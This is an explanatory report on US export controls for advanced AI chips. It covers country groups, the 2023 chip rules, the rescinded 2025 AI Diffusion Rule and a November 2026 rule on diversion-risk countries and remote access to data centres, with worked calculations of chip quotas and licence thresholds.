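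The most immediate change for exporters was the end of the National Security Column 2 licence requirement, which, according to *Exporting to India Is Getting Easier*, had covered a wide range of lasers, sensors, optical equipment and electronic components. BIS also had to rewrite a sample exercise in its regulations, replacing India with Chad as the example of a destination that needed such a licence.

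More sensitive goods still needed permission, but A:5 status let exporters use the broader version of Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for trusted destinations. An exporter using STA has to keep records and get written assurances from the buyer. This is a burden at first, but it is quicker than applying for every shipment. Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements for India* expected aerospace, defence and other high-tech manufacturers to gain most. BIS also dropped a rule that required exporters to report certain exports to India electronically, whatever their value. Some thermal cameras and satellite equipment stayed under the old licence requirement.

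### What a group changes

For most goods, whether a licence is needed depends on the Commerce Country Chart, a table of countries and reasons for control that is separate from the groups. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* explains that exporters mainly use the groups to find out whether a licence exception is available. While the Emirates was in D:4, for example, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone controlled for missile technology reasons at a trade fair there. BIS expected the 2026 promotion to save about 50 licence applications a year.

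The chip rules are unusual because they use the groups for the licence requirement itself. They also use them to set the review standard, which is the attitude that officials bring to an application:

- Under a **presumption of approval**, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to.
- In a **case-by-case review**, they start with no stated leaning and weigh the particular sale.
- Under a **presumption of denial**, the applicant has to overcome an expected refusal.

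None of these is a guarantee, and a favourable presumption can still mean months of waiting or strict conditions.

eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of the regulations that contains most of the chip controls, has a simple example for certain quantum equipment and the technology for making the newest kind of transistor. Applications for countries in A:1, A:5 and A:6 get a presumption of approval, those for D:1 and D:5 get a presumption of denial, and those for everyone else get a case-by-case review. High-bandwidth memory follows another pattern. It needs a licence only for Macau and D:5, and even there a buyer with its headquarters elsewhere, such as a South Korean company's plant in China, enjoys a presumption of approval. A Chinese company in the same city faces a presumption of denial.

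BIS also treats AI chips more strictly than many other sensitive goods. In 2024, its general policy for items under ordinary national security controls was to approve sales to China if both the buyer and the use were civilian. The 2023 chip rule set a presumption of denial, with no such allowance for civilian sales. BIS justified its chip controls by citing China's strategy of military-civil fusion, which channels civilian technology to the armed forces (BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*). A buyer's promise of civilian use is less reliable if the buyer may have to share what it learns with the military.

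### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The first chip rule hardly used the groups. In October 2022 BIS required a licence for advanced chips going to or within China (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls*, 2022). It added Macau in January 2023 because chips might pass from there to the mainland (Thompson Hine, *BIS Includes Macau Under Semiconductor Export Controls Implemented Against China*, 2023).

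A year of experience showed the weakness of a rule about one country. BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It wanted to close routes through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. In October 2023 it therefore extended the licence requirement to three of the D groups, with an exclusion:

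**licence needed = in D:1, D:4 or D:5, and not in A:5 or A:6**

The rule covered the Gulf states because Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman, Bahrain and, at that time, the United Arab Emirates were all in D:4, the list concerned with missile technology, including rockets and drones. None of them was in A:5 or A:6. A company in Riyadh therefore needed a licence for servers even if it wanted them for an Arabic chatbot.

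Israel also has a missile mark, plus marks for nuclear and for chemical and biological concerns, one more than the Emirates had. But it is in A:6, so the exclusion applies and chips sent there need no licence on account of the destination. It is the only country in the current supplement for which the exclusion makes a difference. Taiwan is also in A:6, but its only D mark is for chemical and biological concerns, which the chip rule ignores. India has no D mark and would have avoided the requirement even without its promotion.

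The 2023 rule was more lenient toward countries that BIS considered a route to China and not a threat in themselves. BIS reviewed license applications for destinations outside Macau and Country Group D:5 with a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced a worldwide requirement, but BIS enforced it only for the old D groups, with the same exclusion, and for companies based in D:5 or Macau. The November 2026 rule then put the D groups back into the text, as Morrison Foerster notes.

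### One server order, three destinations

Suppose that in December 2023 an American manufacturer received three identical orders, each for ten servers with eight H100s apiece. The buyers were private companies in Japan, the United Arab Emirates and China, all locally owned and with no link to weapons work. The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is far above the main threshold.

| | Japan | United Arab Emirates | China |
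|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant groups in 2023 | A:1, A:5 | D:4 | D:1, D:4, D:5 |
| Licence needed for the destination? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exception for less powerful chips? | Not needed | Not available | Not available |
| Review standard | None | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |

The manufacturer could ship the Japanese order as soon as it had checked the buyer. The Emirati order had to wait for approval from officials, who expected to grant it, and the Chinese order would almost certainly be refused.

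If all three buyers had been subsidiaries of a Chinese company, the headquarters test would have put even the Japanese order under a presumption of denial.

The exception in the table, Notified Advanced Computing, covers weaker data-centre chips and also powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as the fastest gaming cards. If the manufacturer had been selling gaming cards instead of H100s, it could have shipped them to the Emirates on a written purchase order. To ship them to China, it would have had to notify BIS first and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it could use the exception. The exception doesn't cover military buyers in either country.

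Two of the three columns have since changed. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it qualifies for case-by-case review if the exporter supplies the extra information BIS asks for.

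The Emirates is no longer in Country Group D, so the 2023 formula would have exempted it completely. To prevent this, BIS named the country in the chip rule. A private Emirati buyer still needs a licence unless BIS has approved it individually. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a similar limit on STA, which is available only to approved entities even though the whole country is in A:5.

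### What the lists measure

Reusing an old list makes sense because exporters already know it and BIS can apply it at once. The risks also overlap to some extent, because a port that lets missile parts through unchecked will probably let servers through too.

BIS's own later findings show that the D groups are a poor guide to where chips are diverted. In November 2026 it named five countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The 2023 formula had covered none of them. Singapore was in a favoured group, and the other four were not in any D group or in A:5 or A:6. Yet the formula required licences for Moldova and Mongolia because they were in D:1.

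This comparison is a little unfair to the officials of 2023. Smugglers prefer countries where no licence is needed, so the risk in Malaysia may have grown partly because the rule left Malaysia out. But any fixed list has this problem, and BIS revises this one mainly when embargoes end or defence ties deepen, so it will be slow to reflect changes in smuggling routes.

Wassenaar membership is also weak evidence of how a country controls chips. Members agree to control the goods on a common list, but that list does not include the US chip controls, which the US regulations describe as a type that only the United States maintains. A member that follows the Wassenaar list may therefore have no law that lets its customs officers stop an H100 on its way to China. Chipmaking equipment is a partial exception. The regulations waive the US licence for some foreign-made equipment shipped from a country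 that controls the same items and reviews applications in the same way, provided the exporter isn't Chinese-owned. Unlike the Country Groups, this waiver tests a country's law on the goods in question.

The older lists are also based on the assumption that a dangerous item has to cross a border, as a missile part does, so they don't account for remote access. No column in the supplement records whether a country checks who rents its computing power.

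Finally, each country group affects the licensing rules for too many kinds of goods at once. When BIS wanted to reward the Emirates with easier access to military and space goods, it had to write a special clause to keep control of chips. If BIS punished a country for chip smuggling by moving it to a worse group, the country could also lose licence exceptions for aircraft parts, satellites and laboratory equipment, which would hurt companies that had never bought an AI chip.

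## The three-tier scheme of January 2025 and why it was dropped

The 2023 chip rule determined which destinations needed a licence but did not limit how many chips a country could have in total. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS released a week before President Biden left office, required a licence for AI chips sent anywhere in the world, exempted a small group of close partners, and capped the total computing power that most other countries could buy.

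The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives its reasons for the rule in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Its earlier controls covered places where even a few advanced chips might help a hostile army. The new rule targeted clusters of chips large enough to train the most advanced models. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion in any foreign country, including allies with strong export controls. But it also expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and it thought US developers might need large clusters abroad. It therefore limited quantities instead of banning sales.

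### The three tiers

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

BIS named two criteria for this list. A country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests it shared with the United States. BIS published no scores or thresholds, so nobody outside the US government could check why a country had passed or failed. When BIS applied the same list to AI models, it described the second criterion in terms of economic benefits instead.

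Country Group A:5, the standing list for the closest partners, had 37 members in 2018. Only 17 countries from A:5 reached the top tier, along with Taiwan from A:6.

A company could buy chips without a licence if it was both located and headquartered in the top tier, so an Indian-owned data centre in London did not qualify. The buyer had to sign a one-time certificate with three promises:

- It would not pass the chips to a company located or headquartered outside the top tier.
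- It would not rent such a company enough computing power to train a model covered by the new control on model weights.
- It would not supply the chips for any use or user that US export law prohibits.

If the buyer's orders added up to a total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter also had to send the certificate to BIS.

The barred tier consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, including China and Russia. BIS kept its strict rules for them, with a presumption of denial that also applied to their companies abroad.

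Every other country was in the middle tier. India, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Israel were among those facing caps (O'Melveny). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at approximately 120, which seems too low. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* counts 19 low-risk destinations, including the United States, and 25 embargoed ones. Subtracting these from the 193 United Nations members plus Taiwan and Macau leaves about 150.

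### The limits for the middle tier

A buyer in the middle tier could get chips by three main routes. For a small order, it could use a licence exception that covered up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year. Dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives

**26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 H100s a year**

The limit applied to the buyer's whole corporate group, so a company couldn't multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The exporter had to ship without a distributor and obtain a certificate that the buyer was still under its limit. It also had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more.

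For a larger order, the exporter could apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips in the country reached 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further applications. This cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

**790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s**

A country's quota limited its total stock of chips, so it didn't get a fresh allowance each year. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. BIS required a purchase order with every licence application so that exporters couldn't reserve part of a quota for customers they hadn't found yet. Licences would generally expire after a year.

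If a country's government gave the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could raise the country's cap by up to 100 percent, to about 99,800 H100s. No country ever got this increase. The rule's list of such countries was empty when BIS published it and still empty in a July 2025 copy of the regulations, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

The national cap was less restrictive than it looked, because the regulation counted only chips "licensed" to a destination, which appears to leave out chips shipped under the small-order exception. Ten unrelated companies that each bought the maximum under that exception for three years would together have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than the national cap, without any of it counting toward the cap. This helped ordinary customers, but a smuggler who controlled several apparently unrelated companies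 could also have exploited it.

### Validated companies

Under the third route, a data-centre company could apply to become a validated end user and, once approved, import chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule split it into national and universal versions.

A national validated end user could run data centres in one approved country and needed a separate approval for each additional country. Companies from the middle tier could apply. The limits below applied to each company in each country, and chips bought this way did not count towards the country cap.

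| Period | Limit per company and country (TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 119,900 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 169,900 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 219,900 |
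| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 269,900 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

Every limit in the table is a round number of chips multiplied by 15,825, which is almost exactly the TPP of an H100. Officials therefore probably began with figures such as 40,000 and 320,000 H100s and converted them to TPP. BIS says it set the limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

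By 2027 one validated company could have had more than six times as many chips as BIS would license to all the unvalidated buyers in its country. To qualify, it had to meet demanding conditions, set out in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation. They included:

- security controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, with an annual check by an accredited assessor;
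- a way to show that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between them and nearby secure servers;
- lists of customers, and chip inventories twice a year;
- no dependence on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in China or other D:5 countries;
- safeguards against use of the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

The company's government also needed an arrangement with the United States. If either government cancelled it, the company could lose its status.

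The universal version was for companies headquartered in the top tier, mainly large cloud providers. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside the barred tier, but restricted how they distributed their computing power:

- A provider could put at most 25 percent of its total outside the top tier.
- It could put at most 7 percent in any one country outside the top tier.
- A US provider also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.

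Suppose an American provider owned the equivalent of one million H100s. It had to keep 500,000 at home and could place up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. It would therefore have needed at least four countries to place all 250,000.

The 70,000 chips it could install in India exceed the 49,900 that BIS would license to all unvalidated Indian buyers over three years. India could thus have hosted plenty of computing power, but American companies might have owned much of it. A government that mainly wanted fast AI services could accept that, but it was a worse outcome for one that wanted its own companies to own the infrastructure.

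### The control on model weights

A buyer with no chips could still run an advanced model if it obtained the model weights. The Diffusion Rule therefore restricted weights too, which the law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes as a first for the US. The restrictions covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations.

BIS used the number of operations as a rough measure of a model's abilities. Models below the threshold were already stored around the world, so controlling them would have achieved little. BIS was stricter with weights than with chips because weights are easy to copy, and nobody can recall the copies after even one successful theft.

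The number 10²⁶ is easier to grasp as training time. If a training run achieves 40 percent of the H100's dense 16-bit rate, an assumption made only for illustration, the chip time needed is

**10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 989.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.53 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days**

With the 1,699 H100s allowed under the small-order limit, the training run would take nearly five years, so a buyer could not realistically train the most advanced models, as BIS intended. The 49,900 H100s allowed under the country cap could finish the same run in about 59 days, but only if one developer could use nearly all the chips in the country for that time.

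Exporting controlled weights required a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume denial for companies headquartered outside the top tier. Companies headquartered in the top tier could use a licence exception to store weights anywhere outside the barred tier, if the building met the security standards. An American developer could therefore keep its model in its own secure data centre in India but could not normally give a copy to an Indian company.

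The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips covered by US law, so a French developer that trained a large closed model on Nvidia processors would have had to comply.

BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It said it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal them. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever a better open model was released. A company could adapt an open model without making it subject to the control if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

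Under the scheme, customers could still use a model over the internet. A bank in Brazil, for example, could send questions to an American model without a licence, because the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

### The case for the scheme

The Diffusion Rule's published quotas let companies plan. Under the 2023 rule, a Saudi buyer needed a licence but had no official figure for how many chips the United States would allow. The Diffusion Rule set a figure for three years, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a public dashboard to show how much of each quota remained. The buyer could also have received up to 1,699 H100s a year without a licence, so the scheme was in some ways a relaxation for the Gulf states. But the bureau gave no figures for the years after 2027.

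The limits also rewarded good security. A government could double its country's cap by giving assurances, and a company could earn a much larger allowance by protecting its data centres. Under the older lists, a country in a favoured group had little to gain from doing more, and one in a D group had no published way to get better treatment for its chips. The Diffusion Rule set out what middle-tier companies had to do to earn the larger allowance, but it gave their governments no comparable route into the top tier.

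The worldwide licence requirement would have left smugglers fewer countries to divert hardware through. All five countries that BIS later identified as diversion risks, including Malaysia and Singapore, were in the middle tier. If BIS had enforced the scheme, large orders in those countries would have needed a licence or validated status from May 2025, eighteen months before the November 2026 rule introduced a licence requirement. That is a strong argument for the scheme, although the small-order exception would have remained a weakness.

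### The objections

The scheme's most visible problem was that it divided the European Union. Ten member states were in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece, were in the middle tier. Goods normally move freely between EU countries, but a German company that bought chips under the top-tier exception could not pass them to a Polish company without permission from BIS.

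Classifying EU states individually can be defended, because they enforce export controls through their own authorities and some may do it better than others. A validated German provider could also have built data centres in Poland. But BIS gave no evidence that Poland was worse than Spain at preventing diversion, and a Polish start-up could reasonably have felt that the United States had given its German competitor an advantage.

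India and Switzerland had a similar grievance. Both were in A:5, and exporting AI chips to them had not required a destination-based licence. The same was true of Israel and Singapore, which were in A:6. The scheme demoted all four countries, though the US government still described them as partners. Most of their buyers would have needed far fewer than 1,699 H100s a year, and larger ones could have sought validated status. However, a company that wanted a big cluster would have had to satisfy American inspectors or compete for a share of a national quota equivalent to 49,900 H100s. The quota was measured in TPP, so a chip twice as powerful would have used twice as much of it.

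BIS estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions. At the 29.6 minutes it allows for each licence application, exporters would have spent about 395 hours on paperwork. The estimate does not include the work of BIS staff, who would have had to inspect security plans, track quotas for about 150 countries and help negotiate assurances. BIS also aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days. Because the exceptions would have kept most small orders out of the queue, the difficulty of each application was a bigger problem than the number of applications.

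Critics also feared that capped buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration shared the underlying concern, and its July 2025 order on AI exports aims to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" (White House, 2025). The danger was probably modest in the short run, because China's chipmakers had little advanced capacity to spare and a middle-tier company that wanted validated status had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because a government that expects a permanent limit on its purchases of American chips has reason to support an alternative, even if the first Chinese systems it buys are worse.

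American industry was divided over the rule. According to Steptoe, several prominent AI and technology firms publicly said it hindered American business without addressing the security concerns, while other AI companies supported it. The docket lists 67 public comments by the May 2025 deadline (Bureau of Industry and Security (2025)).

### Non-enforcement in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it was abandoning the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries. The diplomatic complaint is the easiest to support, because many close partners were outside the top tier. The effect on innovation is harder to judge because nobody had to comply with the caps.

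The department had not yet repealed the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told officials not to enforce it, and a formal notice was to follow (Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*). BIS also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The notice did not appear for eighteen months, and during that time the published regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement that officials had been told not to enforce. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised clients that the rules made between October 2022 and December 2024 were in effect, which required licences for exports to the D groups but not to India or Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that BIS had not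 addressed the status of the control on model weights. A developer deciding whether to store a large model abroad had to guess whether the general promise of non-enforcement covered that control.

The more serious uncertainty concerned the headquarters test. The Diffusion Rule had narrowed the paragraph containing this test so that it covered only the weaker AI chips. This was harmless while the worldwide requirement covered the powerful ones, but once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, an exporter could argue that no enforceable rule covered an H100 sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

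BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap that may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences, and reports that Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap. Any gap would have lasted just over a year, not 18 months, from the May 2025 announcement to the clarification. How many chips Chinese companies bought this way, if any, is unknown.

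Companies also had to guess what would replace the scheme. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possibilities, including stricter worldwide licensing without tiers, controls aimed at smuggling centres in Southeast Asia, and direct negotiations between governments. The administration later used the last two. In July 2025 it also set up an export promotion programme. *Promoting the Stack*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the programme as in some ways an alternative to the diffusion framework. The order that created it offers support for packages of American AI technology and hardly mentions export controls.

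### Formal repeal and the parts that survived

BIS formally rescinded the scheme, which it said it had never enforced, on 19 November 2026. The same document contains the replacement rule, which has a much shorter list of countries. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and some of the licence exceptions.

The two parts that survived, according to Morrison Foerster, are the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips and the exception for manufacturers. As written in January 2025, the exception allows private companies outside the embargoed countries to receive controlled chips without a licence to develop, produce or store such products for permitted customers. They cannot use the chips to train models, and their parent company cannot be based in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also record how many chips enter and leave each site,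 and update the records at least every six months. Without this exception, a factory in Malaysia that installs Nvidia processors in servers for American customers could need a licence for parts that will soon leave the country.

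## The November 2026 rule and its list of diversion-risk countries

The rule that replaced the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 requires a licence only for the destinations and uses it lists, and most countries are not listed. Buyers in Poland, Switzerland and India, whose chip imports the Diffusion Rule would have capped, are again free of licence requirements based on location.

The new rule deals with two ways Chinese companies can benefit from American chips they are not allowed to buy. Somebody may ship the chips on to China from a third country, so BIS now requires a licence to export them to five countries where it thinks this is likely. Or the chips may stay in the third country while Chinese customers use them over a network, so BIS also requires a licence for foreign data centres that rent out a lot of computing power to such customers. The rule also makes it harder for designers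 in certain countries to have advanced processors made abroad.

### The five named destinations

The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies need a licence to export AI chips to any of them, re-export chips there from another country, or transfer chips within one of them. In its summary of the rule, BIS says the countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and later it calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different standards, since a risk can be above normal and still acceptable. BIS doesn't quantify either standard, so a government outside the list can't tell how close its country is to being added.

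The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Commerce could therefore list a country without consulting the State Department, which would have to deal with the diplomatic consequences. The summary describes no procedure for removing a country.

BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with more than placement on this list. It may restrict imports, lower a country's export control status, put foreign companies on the Entity List (the main US blacklist for exports), or temporarily ban exports to those companies. Import restrictions could cost a country that sells a lot of electronics to the United States far more than losing some AI chips.

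American-owned companies are exempt from the five-country requirement if they submit monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Companies from allied countries get no such exemption, so a Japanese telecoms company that can install H100s in Osaka without a licence needs one to install them in Johor, Malaysia.

Security is one argument for this difference, because US courts can reach an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian or Japanese one. But the exclusion also gives American cloud providers a commercial advantage in Southeast Asia and Brazil, which suits an administration that wants to sell American AI services abroad. American-owned data centres can still have Chinese tenants, so the separate control on renting applies to them too.

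### The control on remote access

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries that could not receive the chips themselves.

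The new section of the regulations, § 744.24, controls the supply of the chips and leaves the old opinion on cloud services partly in place. This is less direct than treating remote access as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

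A later change of use can also require a licence. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and two years later rents them to a company from Shanghai. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster notes that the usual de minimis allowance does not apply, so a covered American chip remains subject to the rule after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server.

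A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP. For the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, that is

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips**

A data centre can thus rent out 757 H100s to a Chinese company, and the 758th takes it over the limit. Newer chips use up the allowance faster. Each graphics processor in Nvidia's GB300 can perform about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The calculation becomes

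**12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips**

Nvidia's large GB300 racks hold 72 of these processors. Two racks stay under the limit and three exceed it.

The limit is far too low for training a leading model. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold. They would be enough to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users.

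Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres". These are sites that a network joins so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company rents out 500 H100s at one site and 400 at another to the same Chinese customer, neither site exceeds the limit alone. If the sites are linked, the total is

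**(500 + 400) × 15,832 ≈ 14.2 million TPP**

and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computers that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. This would help it answer users' questions, since each site can do that independently, but would be much less useful for training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. The control is therefore likely to limit training more than everyday use of finished models, although BIS wants to limit both.

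If the limit is exceeded, BIS reviews licence applications case by case, as it now does for some chips sent to China itself. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because it does not see the same threat in them. A Chinese shopping platform can therefore keep renting chips in Malaysia for this purpose. But the same hardware can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on whether the data centre's operator knows what its customer is running, and many cloud providers avoid checking.

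Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, BIS says they may "face future export restrictions". For a company that needs new chips every year or two, losing access to the next generation is a serious threat, even if BIS cannot retrieve the chips already installed.

The control covers only overseas data centres. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. US authorities can inspect a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Johor, but the computing power is just as useful to the customer in either place.

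### Foundries, packagers and chip designers

A company that cannot buy an AI chip may try to design one and have a foundry such as TSMC make it. Since January 2025, BIS has told foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip, unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list or the manufacturer can show otherwise. One way to do this was to have a trusted packager confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

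The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption if the designer is in a destination where AI chips need a licence. The location of the designer's ultimate parent can matter too. BIS says it wants to oversee companies from certain countries when they use advanced factories in third countries.

This means the five-country list also affects companies that never wanted to buy an AI chip. For example, a start-up in Penang, Malaysia, might design an advanced processor for cameras or cars. Unless the start-up has approved or authorised status, its foundry must now presume that the processor is an AI chip and has fewer ways to show that it isn't. A foundry with plenty of other customers may decide that a small order is not worth the trouble. Malaysia and Singapore both want more chip design at home, so this part of the rule could matter to them long after the current dispute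 about data centres.

### Who wrote the rule

Shortly before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing it, citing two people familiar with the process. When BIS released the text, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told the press, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

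Both accounts could be true if Commerce staff turned other people's decisions into regulations. BIS may have meant to show that the White House backed the rule, or to distance itself from the rule. Outsiders can't tell whether the licensing and enforcement staff who handle diversion cases chose the five countries.

Politics probably affected the rule's timing. BIS filed it on 16 November, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang a week later. Lawmakers were already asking whether officials had mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, and House Democrats requested records about it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). But companies had been waiting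 for a remote access rule for some time, and BIS is unlikely to have written the 132-page text in a few days.

BIS issued the November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. Companies and foreign governments therefore had three days between the filing and the start of the new requirements. A long warning would have let buyers in the five countries stock up, so there was a good reason for speed, but it meant that nobody outside the government could point out mistakes before the rule took effect.

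### The evidence of diversion

Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Assuming, for illustration, that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.07 million H100s.

Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

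The gap shows that many servers reach China indirectly, but they don't necessarily contain restricted chips, because the trade category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. The Indonesian and Malaysian shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost so much. Their argument is persuasive because memory prices have raised the cost of all servers in 2026, but not by enough to explain an average of $400,000.

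They put the value visible in public statistics for 2026 at about $11 billion or more. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips at eight per server. Even at 2 kilowatts per chip, those would total 0.44 gigawatts. So the public figures for 2026 support less than a third of the estimate, and the rest depends on other years and on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

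The price evidence fits the listing of Indonesia and Malaysia but has no bearing on Brazil, which is far from the trade routes in question. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States. If they are right, a list of risky foreign countries misses the main problem, and American customs and sales checks deserve at least as much attention.

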